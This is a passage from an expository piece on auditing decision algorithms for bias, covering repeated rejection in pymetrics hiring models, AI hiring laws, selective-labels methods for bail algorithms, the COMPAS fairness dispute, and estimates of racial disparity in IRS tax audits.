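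The observed rate was higher than independent decisions would produce, whatever the number of applications. Among the 35,712 people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation. If decisions were independent, the overall rejection rate of 42% would leave only about 3% without one, so the excess is roughly 2,500 people. Among the 522 people who applied to ten positions, 4% received no recommendation, which is more striking but represents only about 21 people.

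The design of the system probably explains part of the excess. The company stored each person's gameplay and reused it for 330 days, so one bad session could affect every application in that period. It also used 42 of its models for more than one employer. An applicant scored twice by the same model would get the same decision both times, but this happened to few applicants.

Applicants differ in ability, so separate human recruiters would also reject some people repeatedly. To see how employers behave without a shared vendor, the researchers used an experiment in which Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 invented job applications to 108 large US companies. The rate at which every company ignored the same invented applicant closely matched the rate expected if companies decided independently (p = 0.69).

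The comparison is limited because Kline and colleagues designed their résumés to be equally appealing, which removed the differences in quality that make real applicants succeed or fail together. They also rarely sent an identical résumé twice, so Bommasani and colleagues had to treat résumés with the same name and certain other features as one person. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the excess at pymetrics came from sharing a vendor. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of applicants' quality, and that this affects their finding on repeated rejection but not the one on adverse impact.

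The researchers tested whether people had applied for the wrong jobs. Because each model always produces the same result from the same gameplay, pymetrics could rerun old applicants through models that had never screened them. It scored 939 randomly chosen applicants on 495 models, and each applicant received recommendations from at least 52 of them. Nobody applies to every job, so the researchers then limited each person to models that had also screened people with overlapping applications, about 145 on average. Within this set, an applicant needed 25 applications to bring the chance of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. Only 19 of the 3.4 million applicants had sent 20 or more applications through pymetrics.

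### Whether a shared algorithm leaves more people without work

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that repeated rejection matters less than it seems, because the number of jobs does not depend on how many algorithms employers use. If two firms each hire one of three candidates using the same ranking, the first hires the top candidate and the second hires the runner-up. If they use different rankings, a different person may be left without work, but the firms still hire two of the three.

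Hedden and Raghavan find that sharing one algorithm can make it more or less likely that a whole racial or other social group is shut out, depending on how biased the available algorithms are. If every algorithm ranked some group last, a single shared one would certainly exclude a group, while a mixture might not. If none were that biased, a single shared one could not exclude an entire group, but an unlucky combination of rankings from a mixture still could.

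Hedden and Raghavan's argument is about jobs, while the pymetrics data are about recommendations, so the two findings are compatible. With a fixed cut-off, more varied models would let more people reach a recruiter but would not create more jobs. They think reaching a recruiter does little for someone who does not get the job, beyond offering encouragement or interview practice. Their argument is less reassuring about how long each person stays unemployed. The number of people out of work can stay the same while the same people remain out of work for longer, and Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that long unemployment harms people's finances and health.

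Hedden and Raghavan also see an advantage in sharing an algorithm, because discrimination is easier to trace to one algorithm than to the interaction of many. The pymetrics study supports this. It was possible only because one company held comparable records from 156 employers.

### Laws that require audits or monitoring

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has let employers use an automated hiring tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public and candidates have been notified (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*). Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) point out in *Null Compliance* that these audits measure only disparate impact by race and gender. The city's guidance lets a vendor give an auditor data from several employers, and its worked example appears to pool that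 data. The pymetrics data would have passed the four-fifths rule if pooled this way. Bommasani and colleagues instead want auditors to test each position separately.

Enforcement was weak for the first two years. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Enforcement is difficult partly because employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools. The city struggled to identify violations when employers did not disclose that they used AI, according to the Comptroller's statement, reproduced by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

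The city agreed to most of the recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes an agency with a new commissioner, more staff, a new analytics division and an early focus on algorithmic decisions. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, reports that since January 2026 the city has issued its first fines under the law, but does not name any company fined.

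Federal policy has moved in the opposite direction. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority (Executive Order 14281). In June 2026, the Justice Department concluded that the EEOC's guidelines had pressured employers into race-based decisions, according to CBS News' *DOJ finds EEOC violated civil rights laws with guidelines that pressured employers*. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) explains that the department would limit liability to practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination, and would presume that aptitude tests are job-related. Under that standard, a low impact ratio with a high z would not be enough to establish liability.

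The EEOC has since sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old guidelines on avoiding inadvertent discrimination in hiring, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The description fits the 1978 guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. In December 2026 the commission also voted 2–1 to stop collecting data on the race and sex of companies' workers, which it had used for six decades to look for signs of discrimination, according to *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (Hsu, 2026). The data could not have revealed repeated rejection, because it did not follow individuals from one employer to another, but the agency could use it to choose which employers to examine.

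States and private lawsuits still put pressure on employers and vendors. Mills reports that 14 state attorneys general declared in September 2026 that disparate-impact liability remains valid under state and federal law. That June, a federal judge refused to dismiss most claims in a lawsuit alleging that the software company Workday screens out applicants by race, age and disability. Illinois has banned the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026 and requires employers to give notice when they use AI in those decisions, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026).

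The EU's AI Act classifies software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. The EU has postponed the start of the duties for such systems from 2 August 2026 to December 2027. Providers will have to collect and analyse performance data for as long as their systems are in use. Employers will have to monitor the systems, keep their automatic logs for at least six months and report serious problems. The Act sets no minimum impact ratio, so a provider that checks for bias will still have to decide whether to pool results across clients or test each job separately.

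## Bail decisions: measuring bias when many outcomes are never seen

Shortly after an arrest, a US judge decides whether the defendant can go home until trial. Defendants who go home may miss a court date or be arrested for a new crime, which researchers call pretrial misconduct. Defendants in jail can do neither, so court records never show whether detaining a particular person was a mistake, just as employers never learn how rejected applicants would have performed. Bail outcomes are selective labels, meaning that the judge's decision determines which outcomes are observed.

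In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021) found a way to measure racial bias in a release algorithm without seeing outcomes for detained defendants. They used 595,186 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013, which the courts assigned almost at random to 268 judges. The judges released 73% of defendants, so outcomes are missing for about 161,000 cases. At the same overall release rate, the algorithm recommended release 7.9 percentage points more often for White defendants than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct.

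Liu and colleagues point out that defendants who cannot pay the bail a judge sets may stay in jail. Some outcomes are therefore missing because the defendant lacked money, not because a judge thought the defendant dangerous.

### Why released defendants are a misleading sample

Judges probably rely in part on information that is not in the data, as *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) points out. Suppose two defendants have the same long record, but one brings an employer who vouches for him. The judge releases that one and detains the other. Released defendants with long records are then mostly people whom a judge had reason to trust, and a model trained on them will underestimate the risk of detained defendants with similar records.

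The same selection can mislead an auditor. In this invented example, an algorithm flags some defendants as high-risk, and judges who know more than the algorithm detain some of those it flags. The table includes only defendants who would not commit misconduct.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would not commit misconduct | 600 | 600 |
| Wrongly flagged by the algorithm | 140 (23%) | 240 (40%) |
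| Flagged and detained | 25 | 150 |
| Released | 575 | 450 |
| Wrongly flagged among those released | 115 (20%) | 90 (20%) |

The algorithm's false positive rate is far higher for group B, but an auditor who sees only released defendants finds a rate of 20% in both groups. With ten times as many cases of the same kind, the auditor would still find 20% in both, but the smaller margin of error would make the auditor more confident in this wrong result.

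The problem is worse when the auditor tests the same decisions that determined which outcomes are visible. Equal opportunity, a common fairness standard, requires a system to accept qualified people at the same rate in every group. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, show that the measured difference in these rates is always zero if the auditor looks only at accepted people. Everyone in that sample was accepted, so the rate is 100% in every group, however unfair the system is.

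### Extrapolating to a judge who releases everyone

If a court assigned cases at random and one judge released every defendant, the misconduct rate among that judge's defendants would match the rate for all defendants. No New York judge did this, but many released a high share of defendants. Arnold and colleagues used the differences between judges to estimate the misconduct rate for a "supremely lenient" judge who released everyone.

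The method depends on how cases reach judges, which *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) describes. Each of the city's five county courthouses has a rota of day and night shifts, and a coordinator spreads the cases across the open courtrooms. Judges can ask for particular shifts, but police, lawyers and defendants can hardly predict who will preside. The researchers therefore compared judges only within the same courtroom, shift, day of the week, month and year. They also checked whether lenient judges received different kinds of defendants. Most of the differences were small and chance could explain them, although they were less consistent with chance for Black defendants (p = 0.10) than for White defendants (p = 0.30).

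The estimate then takes three steps, which the researchers carried out separately for each race:

1. Calculate each judge's release rate, and the misconduct rate among the defendants that judge released.
2. Plot the two rates against each other, with one point per judge.
3. Fit a curve through the points and read off the misconduct rate where the release rate reaches 100%.

Misconduct generally rose with the release rate, as expected if lenient judges release riskier people. Among released defendants, 26.6% of White defendants and 33.2% of Black defendants committed misconduct. The table gives the extrapolated misconduct rates for all defendants and the algorithm's racial gap implied by each curve.

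| Curve | White defendants | Black defendants | Algorithm's gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 33.8% | 40.0% | 8.6 points |
| Quadratic | 31.9% | 39.4% | 8.0 points |
| Local linear (gives most weight to nearby judges) | 34.6% | 43.6% | 7.9 points |

The researchers used the local linear curve because it is the most flexible of the three and gives the smallest gap. They tested the extrapolation on a quantity they could calculate for everyone, the misconduct rate predicted from each defendant's record. All three curves came close to the true average. This result is reassuring, but it can't rule out an error caused by information only the judges had. The method also assumes that judges affect misconduct only by releasing or detaining people.

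The local linear figures imply that about 61% of detained White defendants and 67% of detained Black defendants would have committed misconduct if released. The rest, about 57,000 cases over five years, would not have. With the straight-line fit, that number is about 70,000. The method can estimate how many detentions were unnecessary, but it cannot identify which ones.

### From four estimates to a measure of bias

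Arnold and colleagues trained the algorithm on released defendants, using the current charge and criminal history but not race, ethnicity or gender. New York's courts did not use it. The algorithm recommended release for everyone below a risk threshold, which the researchers set so that it would release 73% of defendants, the same share as the judges had released.

Measuring the algorithm's bias requires estimating two numbers for each race. μ is the share of all defendants of that race who would commit misconduct if released, and ρ is the share who would commit misconduct if released and whom the algorithm recommends for release. The researchers knew the algorithm's recommendation for every defendant, so only the outcome was missing, and they extrapolated ρ across judges in the same way as μ. The algorithm's release rate is ρ/μ among people who would commit misconduct and (t − ρ)/(1 − μ)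 among those who would not, where t is the share of all defendants of that race it recommends for release.

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Would commit misconduct (μ) | 0.346 | 0.436 |
| Would commit misconduct, and recommended for release (ρ) | 0.226 | 0.213 |
| All recommended for release (t) | 0.784 | 0.680 |
| Release rate among those who would commit misconduct | 65% | 49% |
| Release rate among those who would not | 85% | 83% |

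The values of t follow from the overall release rate of 73% and a raw racial gap of 10.4 points in the recommendations. About 39% of all defendants would commit misconduct, so the overall measure weights the 16.5-point gap among them by 0.39 and the 2.5-point gap among the rest by 0.61. The result is about 8 points, which matches the published 7.9 apart from rounding. Roughly three quarters of the raw gap therefore remains after comparing people with the same potential for misconduct.

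Most of the bias is leniency towards White defendants who would go on to commit misconduct. The racial gap among defendants who would not have committed misconduct was too small to distinguish from chance, so an audit of only those defendants might have found no bias. A simpler algorithm, modelled on a widely used risk-assessment tool, had an overall gap of 6.7 points.

The algorithm did not use race as an input, yet it was biased in the same direction as the judges it might replace, and more strongly. Using the same curve, Arnold and colleagues estimated the judges' gap at 4.2 points, out of a raw gap of 6.8.

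### When ignoring the missing outcomes would matter more

When Arnold and colleagues repeated the measurement on released defendants alone, the gap was only 1.2 points smaller, a difference of borderline statistical significance. An auditor who ignored the missing outcomes would therefore have reached nearly the same conclusion.

This is probably because New York judges released most defendants at fairly similar rates (77% of White and 70% of Black defendants). A lender that approves one applicant in five would see far fewer outcomes. The distortion can also grow when decision-makers screen one group more harshly, which Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, call a "disparate benefit of the doubt". If only the strongest applicants from a disadvantaged group get loans, that group's borrowers are more creditworthy than its applicants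 in general.

Kallus and Zhou simulated 100,000 loan applicants, half of them from a disadvantaged group, and applied a standard correction that sets a separate cut-off for each group so that people who would repay have the same chance of approval in either group. When they calculated the cut-offs only from past borrowers, the disadvantaged group's was always higher than it should have been. The corrected system looked fair among past borrowers but was still too harsh on disadvantaged applicants. They report a similar failure in data on New York's stop-and-frisk policing, where the correction perpetuated the original injustice.

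### Other remedies and what they assume

The lenient-judge method works only if many decision-makers handle comparable cases and differ in strictness. Arnold and colleagues suggest that it could also work for police officers, benefits examiners, loan officers and doctors. A fully automated system with a single cut-off is equally strict in every case, so an auditor would need another source of variation, such as a policy change that moved the cut-off for reasons unrelated to the applicants.

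*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes a related method called contraction, which earlier bail studies used to compare an algorithm with judges. The auditor starts with the defendants a lenient judge released and uses the algorithm to detain the riskiest of them until the release rate matches a stricter judge's. Everyone who remains was actually released, so the auditor knows their outcomes and can directly compare their misconduct rate with that of the stricter judge's releases. Contraction also requires cases to be assigned to judges roughly at random.

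**Imputation** fills in the missing outcomes with estimates, usually based on people with similar records whose outcomes are known. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) explains that this treats the outcomes as "missing at random", meaning that recorded characteristics account for everything that links the decision to the outcome. A judge who acts on something unrecorded breaks that assumption. The approach also needs some released defendants of every kind, but some defendants may not be eligible for bail at all, as De-Arteaga and colleagues (2018) point out in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*.

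Imputation can distort a comparison between groups even when its average error is the same in both. Valdrighi and colleagues show that the distortion depends on each group's rejection rate multiplied by its average imputation error. Suppose an auditor in New York assumed that detained defendants would have behaved like released defendants of the same race. By the estimates above, that assumption would understate the risk of detained people by about 34 points in both groups. But judges detained 30.5% of Black defendants and 23.3% of White defendants, so the estimated racial difference in risk would be 6.6 points instead of 9.0.

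De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using agreement among decision-makers to fill in missing outcomes. If experts consistently reject a certain kind of case, the auditor assumes that the outcome would have been bad. This is reasonable if the experts agree because they know something, but if they share a prejudice, the assumed outcomes will confirm it.

Doctors face the same problem with comatose patients, because once life support ends, nobody can learn whether the patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) evaluates predictions of recovery using ordinary accuracy measures for the certain cases and experts' guesses for the uncertain ones. Keeping the two apart at least lets readers see how much of the result rests on opinion.

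**Bounds** give the range of results possible given the missing outcomes, rather than a single estimate. If no detained defendant would have committed misconduct if released, the overall misconduct rate would be 20.4% for White defendants and 23.1% for Black defendants. If every detained defendant would have, the rates would be 43.7% and 53.6%. The width of each range equals the share of defendants detained. Similarly, a lender that approves one applicant in five doesn't see how the other 80% would have repaid, so its range would be 80 percentage points wide.

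Wide bounds can still be informative. Arnold and colleagues calculated that if the White rate is 34.6%, the Black rate would have to be 51.6% for the judges' own gap to disappear, which is 17 points higher and near the top of the possible range. Using only judges who released many people narrows the range. At a release rate of 80%, the judges' gap lies between 2 and 9 points, and at 90% it lies between 4 and 7. These results support the finding of bias without relying on any particular curve.

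An auditor can also calculate narrower bounds by assuming a limit on how much unrecorded information matters. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) develops methods of this kind for judges and lenders. The limit is hard to defend because the data cannot confirm it.

In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) apply bounds to the legal question of whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. They measure fairness by selection rates, which can be calculated without outcomes, and accuracy by the share of wrong decisions. In some cases they can construct a replacement algorithm that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. If the current algorithm could still be among the best available given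 the data, the auditor cannot settle the question without further assumptions. They have not yet published an application to real data.

**Random acceptance** requires the weakest assumptions. If a court released a random sample of defendants, the auditor could observe the outcome for everyone in it without extrapolating. The sample need not be large, since by the formula used for earlier cases, detecting the gap between 65% and 49% with 80% power takes about 140 people in each group who would commit misconduct. To include that many, the court would have to release roughly 400 White and 320 Black defendants at random.

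Judges would otherwise have detained about 190 of these people, and by the estimates above, about 120 of them would miss court or be arrested again. Few courts would accept that. A lender might accept the loss on a few hundred small loans, and tax agencies can audit some returns at random without releasing anyone or losing money on loans.

### Removing the bias from the algorithm

*Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2025) uses the same extrapolation to repair an algorithm. If police have treated Black people more harshly, a Black defendant may have more convictions than a White defendant with the same potential for misconduct. An algorithm that counts convictions will then give the Black defendant a higher score, even if it doesn't use race.

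For an algorithm that adds up weighted inputs, the total bias is the sum of each input's weight multiplied by its racial gap among people with the same potential for misconduct. The researchers estimate each gap and subtract it from that input for Black defendants. Any weighted sum of the corrected inputs is then unbiased by this measure.

In a 2024 draft of the paper, a conventional algorithm with 12 inputs gave Black defendants scores 2.5 points higher than it gave White defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Training the model to predict outcomes for all defendants, not just those who were released, reduced the mean squared error (the average squared difference between prediction and outcome) by about 12.5% but barely changed the gap. Correcting the inputs then removed the gap and made the predictions slightly less accurate, leaving the error 12.1% lower than the conventional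 algorithm's.

The correction also removed most of the bias when the researchers calculated it from released defendants alone, which fits the small distortion they had found in 2021. The correction's legal standing is less clear. The repaired algorithm has to know each defendant's race, so a court might consider it unlawful unequal treatment, but the conventional algorithm might also be unlawful because of its unequal effects.

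### COMPAS and the choice of a fairness measure

In all of these results, bias means unequal treatment of people with the same outcome. Another definition can lead to a different verdict on the same algorithm. A dispute over COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending, made this widely known. In *Machine Bias*, an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years. The score was wrong about Black and White defendants at roughly the same overall rate, but it falsely flagged Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of White defendants, and more often mislabelled White defendants as low-risk. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, disputed the analysis and defended the accuracy of its test.

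This pattern can arise even if a score is perfectly calibrated. In the invented example below, 60% of people labelled high-risk and 20% of those labelled low-risk reoffend in both groups. The groups differ only in their base rates, the share of people who reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 400 of 1,000 (40%) |
| High-risk people who reoffend | 150 of 250 (60%) | 300 of 500 (60%) |
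| Low-risk people who reoffend | 150 of 750 (20%) | 100 of 500 (20%) |
| False positive rate | 100 of 700 (14%) | 200 of 600 (33%) |
| False negative rate | 150 of 300 (50%) | 100 of 400 (25%) |

A high-risk label means the same thing in both groups, but someone in group B who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to get one. The conflict follows from how the rates are defined. If p is the base rate and v is the share of high-risk labels that turn out to be right, then

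False positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − false negative rate)

If v is the same in both groups and p is not, the two groups can't have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. The only exceptions are labels that catch nobody who reoffends and labels that are never wrong about anyone they flag. Changing the cut-off or collecting more data does not remove the conflict.

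The New York figures show the same conflict. Among defendants the algorithm recommended for release, about 29% of White and 31% of Black defendants would commit misconduct if released. Among those it recommended detaining, the figures are about 56% and 70%. Comparing defendants who received the same recommendation therefore suggests that the algorithm was, if anything, too lenient towards Black defendants, but comparing defendants with the same potential for misconduct shows 7.9 percentage points of bias against them.

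An auditor must therefore choose a measure and defend it. Arnold and colleagues base theirs on the law. A bail judge's only legal aim is to release most defendants while minimising misconduct, so defendants with the same potential for misconduct should have the same chance of release. This argument is strong for bail but harder to apply to decisions with several legitimate aims.

The result also depends on what counts as misconduct. In about half of the misconduct cases, the defendant was arrested again but never missed a court date, and New York law requires bail judges to consider only the risk of missing court. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods could lead to more arrests and so raise measured misconduct, and their measure takes that difference as given. Their repaired algorithm gave similar results when they counted only missed court dates,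 which makes it less likely that the choice of outcome produced the findings.

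## Tax audits: testing for racial disparity without data on race

Researchers testing how the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) picks tax returns to audit have much less data than the bail researchers, who knew every defendant's race and lacked outcomes for about a quarter of cases. The IRS does not record taxpayers' race, and it learns whether a return was wrong only by auditing it. It audits about one return in 200. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2025) found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. Their data covered about 148 million returns and 780,000 audits for tax year 2014.

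Most of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to low- and middle-income workers that depends on their earnings and number of children. The IRS conducts nearly all audits of these claimants by post. It asks for documents, such as proof that a child lives with the claimant, and generally refuses the claim if the claimant doesn't reply. In about two thirds of cases, it holds back the refund until the audit ends. An automated program called the Dependent Database, which did not use race as an input, chose about three quarters of the audited EITC returns, and no human reviewed its choices.

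### From names and neighbourhoods to a probability

Some names and neighbourhoods are more common among Black Americans than among others, so together they indicate how likely a person is to be Black. Elzayn and colleagues took first names from mortgage applications, and surnames and neighbourhoods from census data. A neighbourhood here is a block group, typically 600 to 3,000 people. They combined the three clues with Bayes' rule, which can be written in terms of odds:

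Odds of being Black = (share Black / share not Black) × first-name ratio × surname ratio × neighbourhood ratio

Each ratio compares how common a clue is among Black people with how common it is among others. Suppose 12% of the population is Black, and a taxpayer's first name is three times as common among Black people as among others, the surname twice as common and the neighbourhood five times as common. The odds that the taxpayer is Black are then 0.12/0.88 × 3 × 2 × 5, or about 4.1 to 1, a probability of 80%.

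Multiplying the ratios assumes that the three clues are unrelated among people of the same race, which is probably false. The researchers got largely the same results using neighbourhood alone, which doesn't require that assumption. With all three clues, 77% of taxpayers had a probability of 10% or less, 4.4% had a probability of 90% or more, and nearly a fifth fell in between.

### Why classifying people biases the result

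The gap in audit rates between Black and other taxpayers can look too small or too large if an analyst counts everyone with a probability above 50% as Black. Suppose a town has two areas. In the first, 800 of 1,000 taxpayers are Black, and in the second, 400 of 4,000 are. An analyst who knows only these shares gives each taxpayer a probability of 0.8 or 0.1, and so classifies everyone in the first area as Black and no one in the second.

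If the tax office audits 3% of Black taxpayers and 1% of others in both areas, the true gap is 2 points. But each area includes people the analyst has put in the wrong group, so the area rates are 2.6% and 1.2%, and the gap appears to be 1.4 points. If the office instead audits 3% of everyone in the first area and 1% of everyone in the second, the analyst finds a gap of 2 points, but the true gap is only 1.2 points because a third of the Black taxpayers live in the second area.

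Elzayn and colleagues used two estimators that keep the probabilities. Let b be a taxpayer's probability of being Black, and let Y be 1 if the IRS audited the return and 0 if not. The first estimator splits each taxpayer between the two groups, so that someone with a probability of 0.8 counts as 80% of a Black taxpayer and 20% of another:

Weighted gap = Σ bY / Σ b − Σ (1 − b)Y / Σ (1 − b)

The second fits a straight line, Y = α + βb, to everyone's data. The slope β is the audit rate the line predicts for someone who is certainly Black (b = 1) minus the rate it predicts for someone who certainly is not (b = 0).

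The table shows each method's result in the invented town. In the last row, being Black and living in the first area each add one percentage point to a base rate of 1%.

| What audit rates depend on | True gap | Classification | Weighted | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race only | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| Area only | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| Both | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 2.4 |

Weighting misses any difference between Black and other taxpayers who have the same probability, because it treats them identically. Regression attributes to race everything that rises with the probability, including the effects of living in a particular area. The two estimates in the last row therefore fall on either side of the true disparity. Classification also comes close in that row, but only by luck, and an analyst couldn't know that from the result.

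### When the two estimates bracket the truth

Elzayn and colleagues prove that the weighted estimate is a lower bound and the regression estimate an upper bound, in large samples, if two conditions hold on average:

1. Among taxpayers with the same probability of being Black, the IRS audits those who are Black at least as often as those who are not.
2. Among taxpayers of the same race, the IRS audits those with a higher probability at least as often as those with a lower one.

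If both relationships are reversed, the upper and lower bounds swap places. If only one is, both estimates err in the same direction and the true disparity lies outside the range between them. The probabilities must also be calibrated, meaning that about 30% of people assigned a 30% probability of being Black are Black.

There were reasons to expect both conditions to hold. Black Americans are less likely to be married, and the rules on who may claim a child probably make audits more likely for unmarried taxpayers. This would produce a racial difference in audit rates that names and addresses do not fully capture. Some research also links distinctively Black names to lower incomes, which could raise audit rates among Black taxpayers with a high estimated probability of being Black.

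To check, Treasury economists matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race. Both conditions held for taxpayers overall and for EITC claimants, and the results were statistically significant (p < 0.01). Voter records from six other states gave similar results. The researchers could not confirm the second condition for people who did not claim the credit, and in North Carolina the true gap for this group was slightly above the regression estimate.

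This check is the strongest part of the method, but it requires knowing the true race of at least some people, and those people have to resemble the rest. Fewer than half of the North Carolina records matched uniquely, and people who register to vote may differ from those who do not. The researchers reweighted the sample to resemble US taxpayers, but reweighting corrects only for recorded differences. The analyst must also decide in advance which group to test, whereas some other audits search the data for affected groups.

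### The size of the gap

| | Weighted (lower bound) | Regression (upper bound) |
|---|---|---|
| All taxpayers | 0.81 points | 1.34 points |
| EITC claimants | 1.96 points | 2.90 points |
| Everyone else | 0.10 points | 0.18 points |

For all taxpayers, the weighted estimate implies that the IRS audited 1.24% of Black taxpayers and 0.43% of others, a ratio of 2.9. The regression estimate implies rates of about 1.7% and 0.36%, a ratio of 4.7. Sampling error is tiny because there are so many returns, and the 95% confidence interval for the lower bound runs from 0.81 to 0.82 percentage points. Narrowing the range between the bounds would require better information about race, not more returns.

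By the researchers' preferred breakdown, racial differences in audit rates among EITC claimants account for about 70% of the gap in audits between Black and other taxpayers. Only about a fifth comes from Black taxpayers being more likely to claim the credit. In an earlier version of the study, Black taxpayers filed 21% of EITC claims and received 43% of EITC audits, according to Stanford HAI's *IRS Disproportionately Audits Black Taxpayers* (2023).

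Without the two conditions, an analyst can conclude very little from the data. In the last row of the invented example, the tax office audits 72 people. If all 72 are Black, the gap is 6 points. If none are, it is 1.9 points in the other direction. Kallus, Mao and Zhou had developed bounds of this kind, which cover every possibility consistent with the data. Elzayn and colleagues report that in the tax data these bounds did not show whether the IRS audited Black taxpayers more or less often than others. Audits are so rare that, in most neighbourhoods, either group could have received all of them.

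### Simulating other ways to choose returns

A gap in audit rates does not show that the IRS chose the wrong returns to audit, because one group might underreport more tax. Ordinary audits cannot show whether it does, since they reveal errors only on returns the IRS already suspected. But the IRS also audits a random sample of returns each year, almost line by line, to estimate how much tax people fail to report. The researchers pooled 71,878 of these audits from 2010 to 2014.

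The researchers first compared claimants who had underreported similar amounts. Black claimants tended to underreport somewhat more than others, but at every level of underreporting, the IRS audited Black claimants at a higher rate.

The researchers then tested other selection rules. They treated the randomly audited EITC claimants as the whole population, ranked them by each rule and simulated auditing the top 1.45%, the share of claimants the IRS actually audits. Because the IRS had already examined every return in the sample, the researchers knew what each simulated audit would find. Two of the rules ranked returns by the true amount of error, which no agency could know in advance. The other two used a model's predictions, based on largely the same information the IRS has. The audit rates by race below use the weighted estimator.

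| Rule | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Average underreporting per selected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% | – |
| True overclaimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| True total underreported tax | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |
| Predicted total underreported tax | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |

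Targeting overclaimed credits led to a higher audit rate for Black claimants than for others, while targeting total underreported tax led to a lower one. Much of the disparity came from the choice of target, as with the health-care score that predicted cost.

Audits aimed at overclaimed credits find different errors from audits aimed at total underreported tax. Of the returns with the largest credit overclaims, 80% listed a child or other dependant whom the taxpayer could not legally claim. About 27% of Black claimants made this error, compared with 16% of others. The researchers suggest that family structure contributes to this gap, because an unmarried person generally cannot claim a partner's child even while helping to support that child. Of the returns with the most underreported tax overall, 86% understated business income. Some of these taxpayers earned well but hid so much income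 that they appeared to qualify for the credit, and this group was disproportionately not Black.

The IRS keeps its selection formula secret, so the simulations cannot prove that the formula's target caused the gap, but there is good evidence that it did. Government documents describe the Dependent Database as a tool for finding people who are ineligible for credits, and the rule that predicted overclaimed credits nearly reproduced the actual audit rates.

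The target explains only part of the gap. If the IRS had known exactly who had overclaimed, the gap would have been 1.08 points instead of 1.96. Prediction errors probably account for part of the difference. For example, the IRS uses birth records to check who a child's parents are, and the father's details were missing more often for children claimed by Black taxpayers.

The simulated rates are also much less precise than the bounds on the overall gap. If EITC claimants made up a fifth of the random sample, as they do of all taxpayers, the top 1.45% of them would be only about 200 returns before weighting.

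### What a random sample costs

Random audits are the most direct way to deal with missing outcomes. Unlike the bail researchers, the tax researchers did not have to extrapolate, because they could look up what the IRS found on returns that no algorithm would have chosen. They still had to assume that a thorough audit finds the truth and that the imputed race probabilities were good enough.

Comparing common errors does not require a large sample. By the formula used for earlier cases, detecting a difference between 27% and 16% in the rate of wrongly claimed dependants with 80% power takes roughly 250 claimants in each group. About a fifth of claimants are Black, so about 1,200 random audits would be enough if the auditor knew everyone's race. The auditor would need more if race had to be imputed, or if the comparison covered only the few returns at the top of a ranking.

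The IRS conducted about 14,000 random audits a year. Auditing an EITC return with substantial business income costs the agency about $370 in staff time, compared with $23 for other EITC returns. At $370 each, 14,000 audits would cost about $5 million, but the random audits probably cost more because they examine returns almost line by line. The agency also gives up revenue the same staff could have collected elsewhere. *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2025) estimates that an extra dollar spent auditing taxpayers above the 90th income percentile yields more than $12, so $5 million spent that way would bring in over $60 million.

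These audits also burden taxpayers who did nothing wrong but must still document their whole return. The IRS needs many of the audits anyway, because federal law requires agencies to measure improper payments.

Elzayn and colleagues calculate that targeting audits at total underreported tax instead of incorrectly claimed credits would raise the share of audited EITC returns with substantial business income from 3% to 93% and increase the cost of the audits nearly tenfold. The additional tax found would exceed the additional cost, but the IRS would probably have to audit fewer claimants until it could train more examiners.

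### What the IRS changed

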